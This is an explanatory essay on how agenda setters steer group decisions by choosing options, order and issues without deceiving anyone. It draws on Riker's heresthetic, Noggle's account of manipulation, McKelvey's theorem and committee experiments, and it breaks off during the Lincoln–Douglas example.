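# Steering a Group's Decision Without Misleading Its Members: Option Selection, Issue Selection and Manipulation

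## What does it mean to steer a group without touching anyone's reasoning?

Whoever decides which options or questions go to a group, and in what order, has some control over the result, even without a vote. Political scientists call this person the agenda setter. Suppose a town committee of seven must decide what to do with an empty building. Four members would most like to sell it. The chair wants a library there, and under the committee's rules only the chair can propose a motion. She asks the committee to choose between a library and a clinic, and five members vote for the library. She has not lied to or threatened anyone, and every member understood the question and voted according to their own preferences. But if she had asked them to choose between a library and a sale, the sale would have won.

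Many people would call the chair's conduct manipulative. But on most philosophical accounts, manipulation involves some damage to the target's reasoning, and the committee members reasoned well. This is why there is a dispute over whether such steering is manipulation at all, who its victim is, and whether it is wrong.

### Heresthetic and rhetoric

The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" from a Greek word for choosing. It means winning by structuring the situation in which other people choose, rather than persuading them. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he described it as "structuring the world so you can win".

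Sources differ on when Riker coined the word "heresthetic". *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) traces it to his 1986 book, while *William Harrison Riker* (Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle, 2001), a memoir by two fellow political scientists, traces it to a 1984 article. That article refers back to a 1983 chapter, "Political Theory and the Art of Heresthetics", so the chapter is the more likely origin. *Comment* (Tulis, 1991) quotes the chapter's definition of heresthetic as the manipulation of "the structure of tastes and alternatives within which decisions are made".

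In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) wrote that rhetoric converts others by persuasive argument, whereas heresthetic means "structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly". A chair uses rhetoric if she makes a speech in praise of libraries, and heresthetic if she leaves the sale off the ballot, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind about libraries, clinics or sales. The word "willingly" distinguishes heresthetic from force and threats.

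Riker's main example in 1984 was how the Constitutional Convention of 1787 chose a method for electing the American president. Under the first plan before the delegates, the national legislature would elect the president. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania and his allies wanted a president independent of the legislature, but they lacked the votes. They responded partly with rhetoric, repeating that election by legislators would breed "cabal and corruption".

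The other part was a series of motions on 17 July. The delegates were due to set the length of the president's term and then decide whether he could serve again. William Houstoun of Georgia moved to postpone the question of length, so the Convention took up re-election first and struck out the ban on a second term, by six states to four. James McClurg of Virginia then proposed that the president serve "during good behavior", in effect for life. His motion failed by four states to six, but it left the delegates with two unattractive prospects. A president elected by the legislature would either have to court legislators for re-election or hold office until he died. Two days later the Convention reopened the whole question. Riker thinks the delegates would almost certainly have kept the ban if they had taken the questions in the original order. He suspects that Morris planned the sequence but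 admits that nobody can verify this.

This case mixes heresthetic with persuasion. Houstoun's postponement changed only the order of business, but McClurg's motion worked at least partly by alarming people. Riker himself calls a later change of heart by Roger Sherman, a delegate from Connecticut, "a remarkable instance of persuasion". The two techniques tend to occur together in real politics, which is one reason to use artificial committees to study heresthetic on its own.

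### Smith, the police and the admitting officer

People ordinarily use the word "manipulation" both for tampering with minds and for arranging circumstances. Noggle illustrates this with a case that the philosopher Joel Rudinow published in 1978. Smith asks the admitting officer of a psychiatric clinic for a bed. He says he has had another terrible fight with his wife and, if turned away, will end the night drunk and brawling, in an emergency ward or in jail. The officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later the police bring him back and say they talked him down from the tower. They suggest a night's observation, and the officer admits him.

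Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith had manipulated both the police and the officer, but Smith used different means on them. The police came to believe, falsely, that he was a suicide risk. Noggle calls this *psychological manipulation*, which works by changing the target's state of mind. The officer believed nothing false about Smith, who had told him the plan directly. Smith instead changed the circumstances until admission was the officer's only workable choice. Noggle calls this *situational manipulation*, which works by changing the target's circumstances or the rules.

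Some situational manipulation still works by changing the target's decision. The officer who had said no now says yes, and is right to, given the new facts. Noggle also includes wrecking amendments here, in which opponents of a bill attach a clause so unappealing that the bill's own supporters vote it down. Other tactics change the outcome without changing anyone's decision. Noggle's example is gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for partisan advantage. In a simple case, five people vote for the Blue party and four for the Red, in three districts of three voters each. If the map-maker puts two Blue voters in each of two districts and one in the third, Blue wins two seats. If she puts three Blue voters in one district and one in each of the others, Red wins two seats, even though all nine people vote the same way as before.

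Noggle counts Riker's cases, including the careful ordering of votes, among the tactics that change only the outcome. That description fits the map-maker better than the committee chair. The nine voters cast the same ballots under either map, whereas the committee members would have cast different ballots on a different motion. Each member's ranking of sale, library and clinic stayed fixed, but a wrecking amendment leaves rankings alone too, since a legislator who liked the original bill still likes it. Whether a tactic used on voters changes their decisions or only the outcome therefore depends on whether a "decision" is a ballot or the ranking behind it. If it is the ballot, the chair's case belongs with Smith's handling of the officer. If it is the ranking, her case belongs with the map-maker's, and so does the wrecking amendment.

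Noggle also compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trick gets someone to take one option while the others stay available, whereas a trap closes options that were open before. Traps work best when the target does not notice them, so people who set traps often use tricks to hide them. An observer who objects to political manoeuvring may therefore be objecting to the trick rather than the trap. To find out whether the trap itself is objectionable, one has to look at cases where nothing is hidden.

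### What "reasoning left intact" requires

The cases that matter here are those in which the steering leaves every member's reasoning intact. That means three things:

- Nobody gives a member a false belief, whether by lying or by a true statement meant to mislead. This covers the procedure as well as the options. A chair who lets members think that the rules forbid a sale has broken the condition.
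- Nobody puts pressure on a member by attaching a cost to voting one way, such as a sulk, a lost favour or a public scene.
- Nobody influences a member in a way that bypasses or impairs deliberation, for example by stirring up a panic or by burying the committee in paper an hour before the vote.

Smith's treatment of the officer fails this test. He didn't deceive the officer, but he used the scene on the water tower to pressure him. Situational manipulation therefore doesn't always leave a person's reasoning intact, because it can also put pressure on them. The chair with the empty building passes, provided she never suggests that a library and a clinic are the only possibilities.

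The condition is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns only how members reason from what is in front of them. It does not require them to have every relevant fact, see every possible option, or know why the chair arranged the meeting as she did. Someone who thinks good reasoning requires every option or full disclosure will say that the chair has interfered with it after all, and part of the later dispute is about this point.

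An agenda setter who respects the condition can still steer the group in at least three ways. She can choose the *options*, deciding which alternatives reach a vote and in what order. She can choose the *issues*, meaning the respects in which the group compares the options, such as cost, safety or legality. For example, the chair might give an hour to running costs and no time to public health. She can also choose the *information*, for example by handing out an accurate survey of library users and withholding an equally accurate survey of clinic patients.

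A single act can pull more than one of these levers. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses nutrition labels on food. The labels give shoppers new information that is true and useful, and they may also raise a new issue by leading shoppers to choose by health where they would otherwise have chosen by taste. The entry raises the possibility that selecting true information could be manipulative even when nothing else about the influence is. The levers are still worth distinguishing because members can notice some omissions more easily than others. A member who wants to sell the building can see that a sale is missing from the ballot, but a member who has never heard of the second survey cannot notice its absence.

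### Three voters and a few terms

A committee of three is enough to show why the choice of questions can matter so much. Ann, Ben and Cal must pick one option from A, B and C, which they rank as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cal | C | A | B |

Ann and Cal prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a *majority cycle*, in which no option beats all the others. Each person's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined.

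An option that beats every other option in one-to-one majority votes is a *Condorcet winner*. Ann, Ben and Cal have none, but they would if Cal ranked B above A while keeping C first. B would then beat A with the votes of Ben and Cal, and beat C with the votes of Ann and Ben. In the story of the empty building, the sale was a Condorcet winner because four of the seven members ranked it first, and the chair kept it off the ballot. With the rankings in the table, a chair has no Condorcet winner to keep off the ballot, but she still has considerable influence over the result because she can choose which pair the group votes on first.

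People also differ in how they vote. *Sincere voting* means voting at each step for the option one prefers, while *strategic voting* means taking later steps into account. Suppose the committee votes on A against B, and then on the winner against C. If everyone votes sincerely, A beats B but then loses to C, which Ann likes least. If Ann foresees this and the others still vote sincerely, she can vote for B in the first round, although she prefers A. B then wins that round with her vote and Ben's and goes on to beat C, so Ann gets her second choice instead of her third.

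Both patterns appear in the records of 1787. James Madison noted that no more than three or four delegates favoured a president for life, yet McClurg's motion won four state delegations, which required at least ten votes. Riker concludes that six or more delegates, including Madison, voted against their true preference to improve their position later. Madison warned in a footnote that the vote was no "certain index of opinion".

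Riker also finds a cycle. In July, election by the legislature beat election by electors. On 24 August a new version, in which the two houses would vote together in a joint ballot, beat the older form of legislative election by seven states to four. The same day electors tied with the joint ballot, four to four with two states divided, so one link in the cycle is strictly a tie. The votes were also a month apart, and some delegates had gone home in between, so they are weaker evidence of a cycle in the delegates' preferences than a table of their rankings would be. Riker also claims that there would have been no cycle if John Rutledge of South Carolina had not proposed the joint ballot. This claim requires less evidence, because the new option made the cycle possible. The delegates saw only a deadlock and passed the matter to a committee, which proposed the electoral college.

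Nobody makes a mistake in any of the examples with Ann, Ben and Cal. This makes it hard to apply the usual way of thinking about manipulation, which looks at what happens inside one person's head. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom *The Ethics of Manipulation* quotes, held that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The chair with the empty building interfered with her members' options but not with the way they reach decisions, so on Raz's view she manipulated nobody. If she did manipulate somebody, the fault must lie outside any one member's reasoning, and it is not obvious where.

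## How can choosing and ordering the options decide a vote?

An agenda setter has three main ways to change the result of a majority vote without changing anyone's preferences. She can choose the order in which the options are put to a vote, keep an option off the ballot, or make a single proposal that the group must accept or reject. All three can work even when people understand the options and vote for what they prefer. When each vote is between two single options and everyone votes sincerely, order matters only if the group has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. The other two methods can prevent even a Condorcet winner from being chosen.

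### Order in a majority cycle

Ann, Ben and Cal form the smallest committee in which the order of votes matters. Majorities of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the chair has them vote on two options and then on the winner against the third. Political scientists call this an *amendment agenda*, because a legislature follows the same pattern when it votes on an amended bill against the original and then on the winner against no bill. The chair can leave any of the three options for the second vote, so there are three possible orders.

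| First vote | Second vote | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if all vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| C against A | Winner against B | B | A |

If members vote sincerely, the option that enters last always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already been eliminated in the first vote. The chair can therefore make any option win by holding it back until the second vote.

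If all the members vote strategically, the first vote goes differently. In every row, a member uses a tactic like Ann's vote for B to stop C, so a majority backs whichever option can beat the last one, and that option wins both votes.

The chair can still obtain any of the three results, but she has to know whether the members vote sincerely or strategically. To get A, she should put A last if they vote sincerely and B last if they vote strategically. Suppose she shares Ann's ranking and puts A last, wrongly believing that the members vote sincerely. She then gets C, the option she likes least.

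*Agendas and Strategic Voting* describes a classroom exercise in which voters holding playing cards of different suits consider several proposals in sequence. When the pairwise votes cycle, the order determines the final outcome, and once voters realize this, they may try to control the agenda. The exercise is designed for teaching and does not test how often people do so.

With four options, the order in which they are voted on can produce a result that every member likes less than another of the options. Dina, Eli and Fay must choose among P, Q, R and S.

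| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | P | Q | R | S |
| Eli | S | P | Q | R |
| Fay | Q | R | S | P |

All three prefer Q to R. But suppose they vote sincerely on P against Q, then on the winner against S, and then on the winner against R. Dina and Eli choose P over Q, Eli and Fay choose S over P, and Dina and Fay choose R over S. The committee ends with R and never compares it with Q, because Q was eliminated in the first vote. So even when a cycle leaves the committee with no Condorcet winner, some outcomes can be worse than others.

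### Leaving out the option that would win

Omission needs no cycle. Take a committee of five with these rankings.

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | X | M | Y |
| Two | Y | M | X |
| One | M | Y | X |

M beats X by three votes to two, because the two members who favour Y join the one who favours M. It beats Y by the same margin, with support from the two who favour X. If the group votes on all three options in pairs, M wins whatever the order, so a chair who wants Y gains nothing by changing it. But if she leaves M off the ballot, Y beats X by three votes to two.

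The two members who favour X are the main losers, because they get their last choice instead of M, their second. M's one supporter also loses, while the two who favour Y gain.

In the story of the empty building, four of the seven members ranked the missing option first, so someone would probably have complained. Here only one of the five members ranks M first. The chair can truthfully say that fewer members rank M first than either rival, and the other four members may not mind losing it. But two of those four would be mistaken about their own interests if they agreed to leave M out, because only M can keep Y from winning. Compromises are easy to leave out because they look weak in a count of first choices, even when they would win every direct contest.

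The chair cannot get X in a pairwise vote by leaving options out, because X loses to both M and Y. She could get X by changing the voting procedure and adding an option. Suppose she holds a single ballot in which the option with the most votes wins, and lists Y in two versions that differ in some detail. If the two members who favour Y split between the versions, each version gets one vote, M gets one, and X wins with two.

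### One proposal, take it or leave it

So far the chair has offered the committee at least two new options. She can often do better by offering only one, if rejecting it would leave the group with something most members dislike. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) applies this idea to public budgets. In its model, an official proposes a budget and residents approve or reject it in a referendum. All residents vote, each independently, and the official knows what they want. To isolate the effect of controlling the agenda, Romer and Rosenthal left out bargaining between voters and any later votes, though they did not think these unimportant.

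Suppose the budget will be 0 if the referendum fails. Five residents have ideal budgets of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 million, and each prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal. The median voter, the one in the middle, wants 4 million. The setter wants 10 million.

If anyone could propose amendments, the group would settle on 4, the Condorcet winner. The residents who want 2, 3 and 4 would vote for it over any higher figure, and those who want 4, 6 and 9 would vote for it over any lower one.

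The median voter wants a budget of 4 and the status quo is 0, so he will vote for any budget between 0 and 8. The setter therefore proposes 7.9 rather than 4. That is 3.9 away from the median voter's ideal, while the status quo is 4 away, so he votes yes, as do the residents who want 6 and 9. The proposal passes by three votes to two. If the setter had proposed 8.1, the median voter would have voted no and the proposal would have failed by the same margin.

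Nobody has misled the median voter, and he is right to vote yes. But he ends up only slightly better off than if the referendum had failed, and almost all the benefit of moving away from 0 goes to the people who want a large budget.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the status quo *q* is below the median voter's ideal *m*, the highest budget that can pass is just under 2*m* − *q*. The setter proposes that budget, or her own ideal if it is lower. The table applies this rule, and its counterpart for when *q* is higher, to the same voters and setter.

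| Budget if the proposal fails | Best result the setter can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 8 |
| 2 | Just under 6 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 |

When the fallback is between 0 and 4, the worse it is for the median voter, the better it is for the setter. She therefore has a reason to want an unattractive status quo, and she has a second source of power if she can influence what happens after a rejection. Once the fallback reaches 4, no increase can pass. If it is 6, most residents would like a cut, but the setter declines to propose one.

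The setter's knowledge of the voters matters here as much as it did in the cycle. Suppose she believes the median voter wants 4 when he wants 3.5. The highest budget that can pass is then just under 7, so her proposal of 7.9 fails and she gets 0. A setter who is unsure what the voters want has reason to propose less than the maximum the model predicts would pass.

### The flying club

The best-known field case of agenda control is a large flying club's vote on how many aircraft its fleet should have and of what kinds. Charles Plott, an economist, and Michael Levine were members. Their 1978 article, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, reports that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still held strong and conflicting opinions about those. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine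 had preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

They used it and got the result they wanted. Noggle cites the case as one in which a chairperson chose the voting procedure to get the planes he preferred. Riker later defended this conduct.

A club can't compare several hundred possible fleets in pairs at one meeting, since each vote would eliminate only one. In the process that Plott and Levine studied, members instead vote between *sets* of options, and the winning set is divided again until one option remains. Each question sounds ordinary and practical, such as whether the fleet should be large or small, but the order of the questions can decide the result even when there is no majority cycle.

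An imaginary club of five shows how. It can have many planes or few, and they can be all alike or of mixed types.

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Many, alike | Few, alike | Many, mixed | Few, mixed |
| Two | Many, mixed | Few, mixed | Few, alike | Many, alike |
| Two | Few, alike | Many, alike | Few, mixed | Many, mixed |

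A small fleet of identical planes is the Condorcet winner. It beats the large fleet of identical planes by four votes to one and each of the mixed fleets by three to two.

Suppose each member votes for the set that contains their favourite fleet. If the chair asks about type first, the club chooses matching planes by three votes to two, then few planes over many by four to one, which gives the Condorcet winner. If she asks about size first, the club chooses many planes by three to two, then matching planes over mixed ones, also by three to two. The club ends up with a large matching fleet, although four of its five members would have preferred a small matching one.

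The result also depends on how members choose between sets. Suppose they vote against the set that contains their *last* choice. On the size question, the two members in the second row now vote for few planes because they most want to avoid a large matching fleet. The two in the third row do the same because they most want to avoid a large mixed fleet. Few planes wins by four votes to one, and the club then chooses the small matching fleet, which is the Condorcet winner.

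Anyone designing an agenda for a real club therefore has to predict which rule of thumb each member will use. Plott and Levine assigned members probabilities of following different rules, rather than assuming that everyone reasons alike.

### Agendas in the laboratory

We cannot tell from a single meeting whether the agenda caused the result, because the club might have chosen the same fleet under any agenda. An experimenter can give committee members known preferences, usually by paying them according to which option wins, and then see which option a particular agenda produces. Plott and Levine first reported their agenda experiments in 1977. They concluded that the flying club's decision could not be dismissed as an accident. They also warned that they did not know how wide a range of circumstances gives an agenda this much influence, or exactly which principles explain it.

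The early experiments severely restricted what members could say to one another, so their results might not hold for real committees, whose members talk. Several theories predicted that the agenda would matter less as communication increased, because members could learn what others wanted and coordinate their votes. Cohen, Levine and Plott tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), using a setting designed to encourage discussion. The agenda was still the predominant factor in the final choice. Limited communication is therefore a less likely explanation for the early results, though talking in a laboratory still differs from dealing with colleagues one will meet again.

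Hersch and Houser's *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott* describes a 1978 experiment by Morris Fiorina and Plott on what committees do when nobody controls the agenda. Fiorina and Plott formed five-person committees, gave the members preferences over the outcomes, and let them decide by majority rule with little or no further procedure. When members cared strongly about the result and their preferences had an equilibrium, meaning an outcome that no majority wanted to leave, the equilibrium predicted the committee's choice. Fiorina and Plott had expected the formal models to fail, but changed their minds after a few pilot sessions.

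This baseline makes the agenda experiments more informative because it shows that groups left to themselves can find an option that a majority would not give up. A chair who leads a group away from such an option has therefore changed the outcome. Fiorina and Plott admitted that their committees met to make only one decision. Members who expect to deal with one another again might vote with later decisions in mind.

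Experimenters have also studied rules that restrict proposals. In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) compared committees using simple majority rule with those under a closed rule, which limits members' freedom to propose alternatives. They tested a prediction known as the *core*, the set of options that no group with the power to make a change would want to leave.

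In the budget example, the core under open majority rule contains only 4. If every change needs both a proposal from the setter and a majority of the residents, the core runs from 4 to 10, because within that range the setter will not propose a lower budget and a majority will not approve a higher one. Kormendi and Plott found that the core predicted the committees' choices relatively accurately under all the procedures they tried. They used a new non-monetary method to give members preferences, whereas earlier experimenters had paid members according to the outcome. Their control experiments compared well with the paid ones, which suggests that the earlier findings did not depend on payment.

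Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, went further by letting a designer steer the group through subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules. The designer could move group decisions towards his own preferences, and the core again predicted the choices accurately. The participants thought the mechanism was fair. Their opinion is better evidence of how such steering looks to group members than of whether it is fair, and it suggests that a group may not protest even when the structure has largely determined its decision.

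Plott is an author of all these experiments. They support the claim that procedures can change a committee's choice under controlled conditions, but they do not show how often chairs outside the laboratory have enough knowledge and authority to use procedures this way.

### Pliny's three-way vote

In all the cases so far, the agenda setter changes which options or questions reach the voters. Riker's 1986 book also retells a case from a letter by the Roman senator Pliny the Younger. In that case, the options stayed the same and the dispute was about how to count the votes.

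When the consul Afranius Dexter died in AD 105, nobody could establish whether he had killed himself or been killed by members of his household, either as a crime or on his orders. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen, or former slaves. Some senators, including Pliny, wanted to acquit them, others to banish them, and others to execute them.

The senators who wanted to banish the freedmen and those who wanted to execute them were ready to vote together against acquittal. The Senate would then decide first whether to punish the freedmen at all, and afterward choose the punishment. Pliny objected that banishment and death were quite different proposals and that their supporters should not vote as one party. He pressed for a three-way vote in which each senator joined the group for acquittal, banishment or death, and the largest group won.

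Some invented numbers show what he stood to gain. Suppose 100 senators have these rankings.

| Number of senators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Acquittal | Banishment | Death |
| 35 | Banishment | Acquittal | Death |
| 25 | Death | Banishment | Acquittal |

If the Senate votes first on punishment or acquittal, punishment wins by 60 to 40. The supporters of acquittal prefer banishment to death, so banishment wins the second vote by 75 to 25. In a single vote on all three options, acquittal wins with 40 votes if everyone votes sincerely. The procedure alone changes the result, so Pliny did not need to hide an option or persuade any senator that the freedmen were innocent.

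Pliny got his three-way division, but his opponents saw that it could let acquittal win. The leading advocate of death dropped his proposal and joined the group for banishment. If his supporters do the same in the invented example, banishment beats acquittal by 60 to 40. Banishment seems to have won in the Senate too. In the example, banishment is the Condorcet winner, and strategic voting lets it win despite the change of procedure.

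This case is useful because both procedures are defensible. Voting on guilt before punishment is natural, and so is counting three different proposals separately. An observer who knew the rules but not the senators' preferences could not have told which procedure favoured Pliny.

### What limits the agenda setter

Letting members propose amendments removes much of the setter's power when a Condorcet winner exists. In the budget referendum, a resident could move to replace 7.9 with 4, and three of the five would support the change. In the committee that was never offered M, any member could have moved to add it. Amendments limit the setter less in a majority cycle. If A is the current proposal, Ben can propose C and win Cal's vote. Ann can then propose B, and Cal can bring back A. Every option loses to another, so the result depends on who can end the debate and when.

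Guaranteeing a Condorcet winner a place on the ballot also helps, but only with a suitable voting procedure. If sincere voters compare single options one-to-one, it will win whatever the order of the votes. It can still lose if the chair divides the options into sets, as the imaginary flying club showed, or if she counts only first choices. For example, on a single ballot listing X, M and Y, M comes last with one vote.

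Strategic voting offers stronger protection. If members vote strategically in a series of votes with two possible answers each, and know the whole agenda and one another's rankings, a Condorcet winner among the options will win. A majority prefers it to any other option, so it wins if it reaches the final vote. At every earlier vote, members can work out where each answer leads, and a majority supports the answer that leads to the Condorcet winner. The members of the imaginary club would reject a large fleet on the first question if they saw that it led to the large matching fleet.

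This protection depends on information that the chair may control. Ann can vote for B to stop C only if she knows that C will come up later and how Ben and Cal will vote. A chair can keep strategic voters from looking ahead, without saying anything false, by announcing one question at a time.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the chair still has some influence over the outcome, even if voters are strategic and fully informed. Much of the theory found that strategic voting greatly reduces an agenda setter's power, but *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that this work assumed amendment agendas, while real legislatures and committees often use other kinds. When every type of agenda common in parliamentary practice is allowed, the agenda has more influence, even on strategic voters.

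Dina, Eli and Fay all prefer Q to R, but sincere voting led them to R when the chair put P against Q, then the winner against S, then the winner of that vote against R. If they vote strategically on the same agenda, they choose P. They can see that S would lose to R in the final vote, so Dina and Eli vote for P over S at the second stage, and P then beats R.

Suppose the chair uses a different kind of agenda. She first asks whether to adopt R or continue. If the committee continues, she asks whether to adopt S or continue. If it continues again, the members choose between P and Q. P would beat Q in that last vote. Eli and Fay expect this and prefer S to P, so the committee would adopt S at the second stage. The first vote is therefore effectively between R and S. Dina and Fay prefer R, so the committee adopts it, with everyone voting strategically and knowing the full agenda. The members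 could get Q, which all three prefer to R, only by making a binding agreement about their later votes. If they merely agreed to reject R and wait for Q, Eli and Fay would have reason to adopt S at the next stage.

The distribution of opinion can also restrict an agenda setter. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that, in models where options differ on several issues, it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of opinion than away from it.

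*No Way Out* (2025), a theoretical analysis of policy-making over time, identifies a weakness in arrangements under which no change of agenda can affect a group's choices. Under the conditions that earlier work had identified as making policy independent of the agenda, a special-interest group can make its favoured policy take effect more often by influencing the committee's decision in some periods, even just one. The interest group still needs the means to influence the committee, but taking power away from the agenda setter can leave the committee more exposed to people who influence its votes directly.

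## How can raising or withholding an issue change the majority?

An agenda setter can change the result without changing the options or the order of the votes, by changing the issues on which people compare the options. Riker treated this as a separate technique. *Heresthetics*, a web page of notes on the subject, reproduces the political scientist Colin Hay's list of Riker's three varieties of heresthetics: control of the agenda, strategic voting and the "manipulation of issue dimensions", where a "dimension" is an issue.

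Suppose three voters must choose between a road and a library. The road is cheaper for voters 1 and 2, but voter 3 would have to pay a levy on land beside it. The road would be noisier for voters 2 and 3, who live near the route, while the library would be noisier for voter 1, who lives next door to its site.

| | Better on cost | Better on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Road | Road |
| Voter 2 | Road | Library |
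| Voter 3 | Library | Library |

Voter 2 cares more about noise than about cost. If the group discusses only cost, and people vote on what they have discussed, the road wins two to one. If somebody raises noise, voter 2 changes sides and the library wins two to one. Voters 1 and 3 vote the same way either way, so a chair who wants to control the result needs to understand only voter 2.

The safeguards that limit a chair's control over options do not stop someone from changing the majority by raising or withholding an issue. With two options there can be no majority cycle, no order of voting to exploit, and nothing to gain from voting strategically. Yet even with both options on the ballot, either could win a majority, depending on which issues people have in mind when they vote.

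### Three meanings of "introducing a dimension"

Writers on heresthetic use the phrase "introducing a dimension" for acts that affect voters in quite different ways.

One is *adding a clause* that changes an option. Suppose a councillor amends the road plan so that lorries may use the road at night. If voter 2 then turns against the road, she is responding correctly to a real change in the plan. The councillor has changed the options, much as a chair does when she replaces one option with another.

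Another is *pointing out a consequence* that nobody had considered. Suppose the plan had always allowed lorries at night, but no one noticed until a resident read it aloud. Voter 2 again changes her vote for a good reason, and she now knows more about the plan. This is close to what Riker calls rhetoric, since the resident changes her mind by giving her a reason. He may have chosen that fact only because it would split the road's supporters, but his motive doesn't make her reasoning any worse.

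The doubtful case is *shifting attention* among considerations that everyone already knows. Voter 2 knows the road will be noisy, but the chair gives an hour to cost and no time to noise, and she votes for the road. Suppose she judges the road to be 3 points better on cost and the library 5 points better on noise. If she gives noise its full weight, the library leads by 2 points. If she gives it only a fraction *w* of that weight because nobody has mentioned it, the road leads by 3 − 5*w* points, so she votes for the road whenever *w* is below 0.6.

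Her reasoning is arguably intact. The chair told her nothing false, put no pressure on her, and did not stop her from raising noise herself. Every meeting has to spend more time on some subjects than on others. But the length of a discussion is not evidence of how much noise matters to her. If the length settles her vote, something other than her reasons has affected it.

One test of the chair's choice of issues is what voter 2 would choose if she wrote down everything she cared about and weighed it at leisure. If she would choose the library, a chair who mentions noise brings her vote closer to her own judgement, and a chair who uses the same technique to keep the meeting on cost takes it further away. The test gives no answer if voter 2 has no settled view of how much noise matters compared with money. Many people probably don't, at least until they have to decide at a meeting. In that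 case neither vote misrepresents her, and the chair has influenced a judgement she had not yet made.

Noggle reports a definition of manipulation by the political theorist Alan Ware that covers some of these cases. It requires, among other things, that the manipulator changes the target's tastes or choices, or the weight the target's reasons carry, and that the target does not know or understand how the manipulator is affecting the choice. Both conditions might hold for Voter 2 if she never noticed how the chair had divided the time.

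*Silence about a fact that voters lack* differs from the earlier cases because voters cannot correct the omission by thinking harder. If the chair alone knows about the night lorries and says nothing, voter 2 has no way to work it out. Her reasoning is still intact in the narrow sense, as with the withheld survey of clinic patients. But selecting evidence this way raises its own problems, even when everything the voters hear is accurate.

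### McKelvey's theorem

Raising an extra issue can move a voter from one side to the other, but it can also remove the Condorcet winner. In a vote on a single quantity, such as spending on roads, the median voter's ideal usually beats every other option. With two issues, there is usually no such option. Plott showed in 1967 that an option is then unbeatable only if the voters are balanced almost exactly around it.

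The political scientist Richard McKelvey drew out what this means for an agenda setter in 1976. His model makes these assumptions:

- The options are all the points in a space with at least two issues, such as every combination of spending on roads and on libraries.
- Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option lies closer to it.
- Voters choose sincerely by majority between two options at a time, and no option is a Condorcet winner.
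- One person chooses the whole series of votes and decides when it ends.

McKelvey proved that this person can then lead the group from any starting point to any other, including points that every voter dislikes. This may take many rounds of voting, but a majority will support each step.

Three voters are deciding how many millions to spend on roads and libraries. Gil's ideal budget is (2, 6), meaning 2 million for roads and 6 million for libraries. Hana's is (8, 6) and Ivo's is (5, 12). They start with a compromise of (5, 8), and the chair proposes three replacements in turn. The table shows how far each budget is from each voter's ideal.

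| Budget | Gil | Hana | Ivo | Who prefers it to the previous budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 8) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | |
| (7, 9) | 5.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | Hana and Ivo |
| (2, 11) | 5.0 | 7.8 | 3.2 | Gil and Ivo |
| (4, 2) | 4.5 | 5.7 | 10.0 | Gil and Hana |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, yet all three voters end up further from their ideals than they began. If anyone could propose (5, 8) again, all three would vote for it, so the chair also needs the power to end the meeting.

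Results like these shaped Riker's view of politics. *Can Populism Be Defended*, which contrasts Riker's views with those of one of his critics, traces his belief that politics is about disequilibrium to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences. If a new issue can break up almost any majority, the losers in every dispute have a reason to look for such an issue.

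Real legislatures look much more stable than this. Their members often look ahead and refuse the first step of such a path, and few chairs know everyone's preferences or control every motion. Rules that separate issues also add stability. If Gil, Hana and Ivo must vote on roads and libraries separately, the median voter decides each question. The result is (5, 6), and no further vote on a single item can change it. Many legislatures have rules of this kind, such as requiring an amendment to stay on the subject of the bill.

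Committees can also stabilise a legislature. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, attribute part of a committee's influence to its role after the full chamber has voted. Committee members help negotiate the final text with the other chamber and can block changes they dislike, which gives others less reason to propose them. Such rules are consistent with McKelvey's theorem, because they remove powers that he gave his agenda setter. But they mean that we can't infer from the theorem alone how often a new issue could change a real group's decision.

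### Lincoln at Freeport

Riker tried to show from historical examples that raising or withholding an issue has changed the majority on important occasions. The political theorist Gerry Mackie has disputed his examples one by one. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) argues that cycles, agenda control, strategic voting and the manipulation of dimensions are not frequent, harmful or irremediable enough to count against democracy. Hinich (2005), in a review of the same title, describes the book as an "excessively argumentative interpretation" of work on social choice.

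Riker's 1986 book begins with Abraham Lincoln's 1858 campaign for the Senate in Illinois against the sitting senator, Stephen Douglas, a Democrat. Douglas held that the settlers of each western territory should decide whether to allow slavery there. In 1857, however, the Supreme Court had ruled in the Dred Scott case that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories. In a debate at Freeport, Lincoln asked Douglas whether the people of a territory could still lawfully exclude slavery before it became a state.

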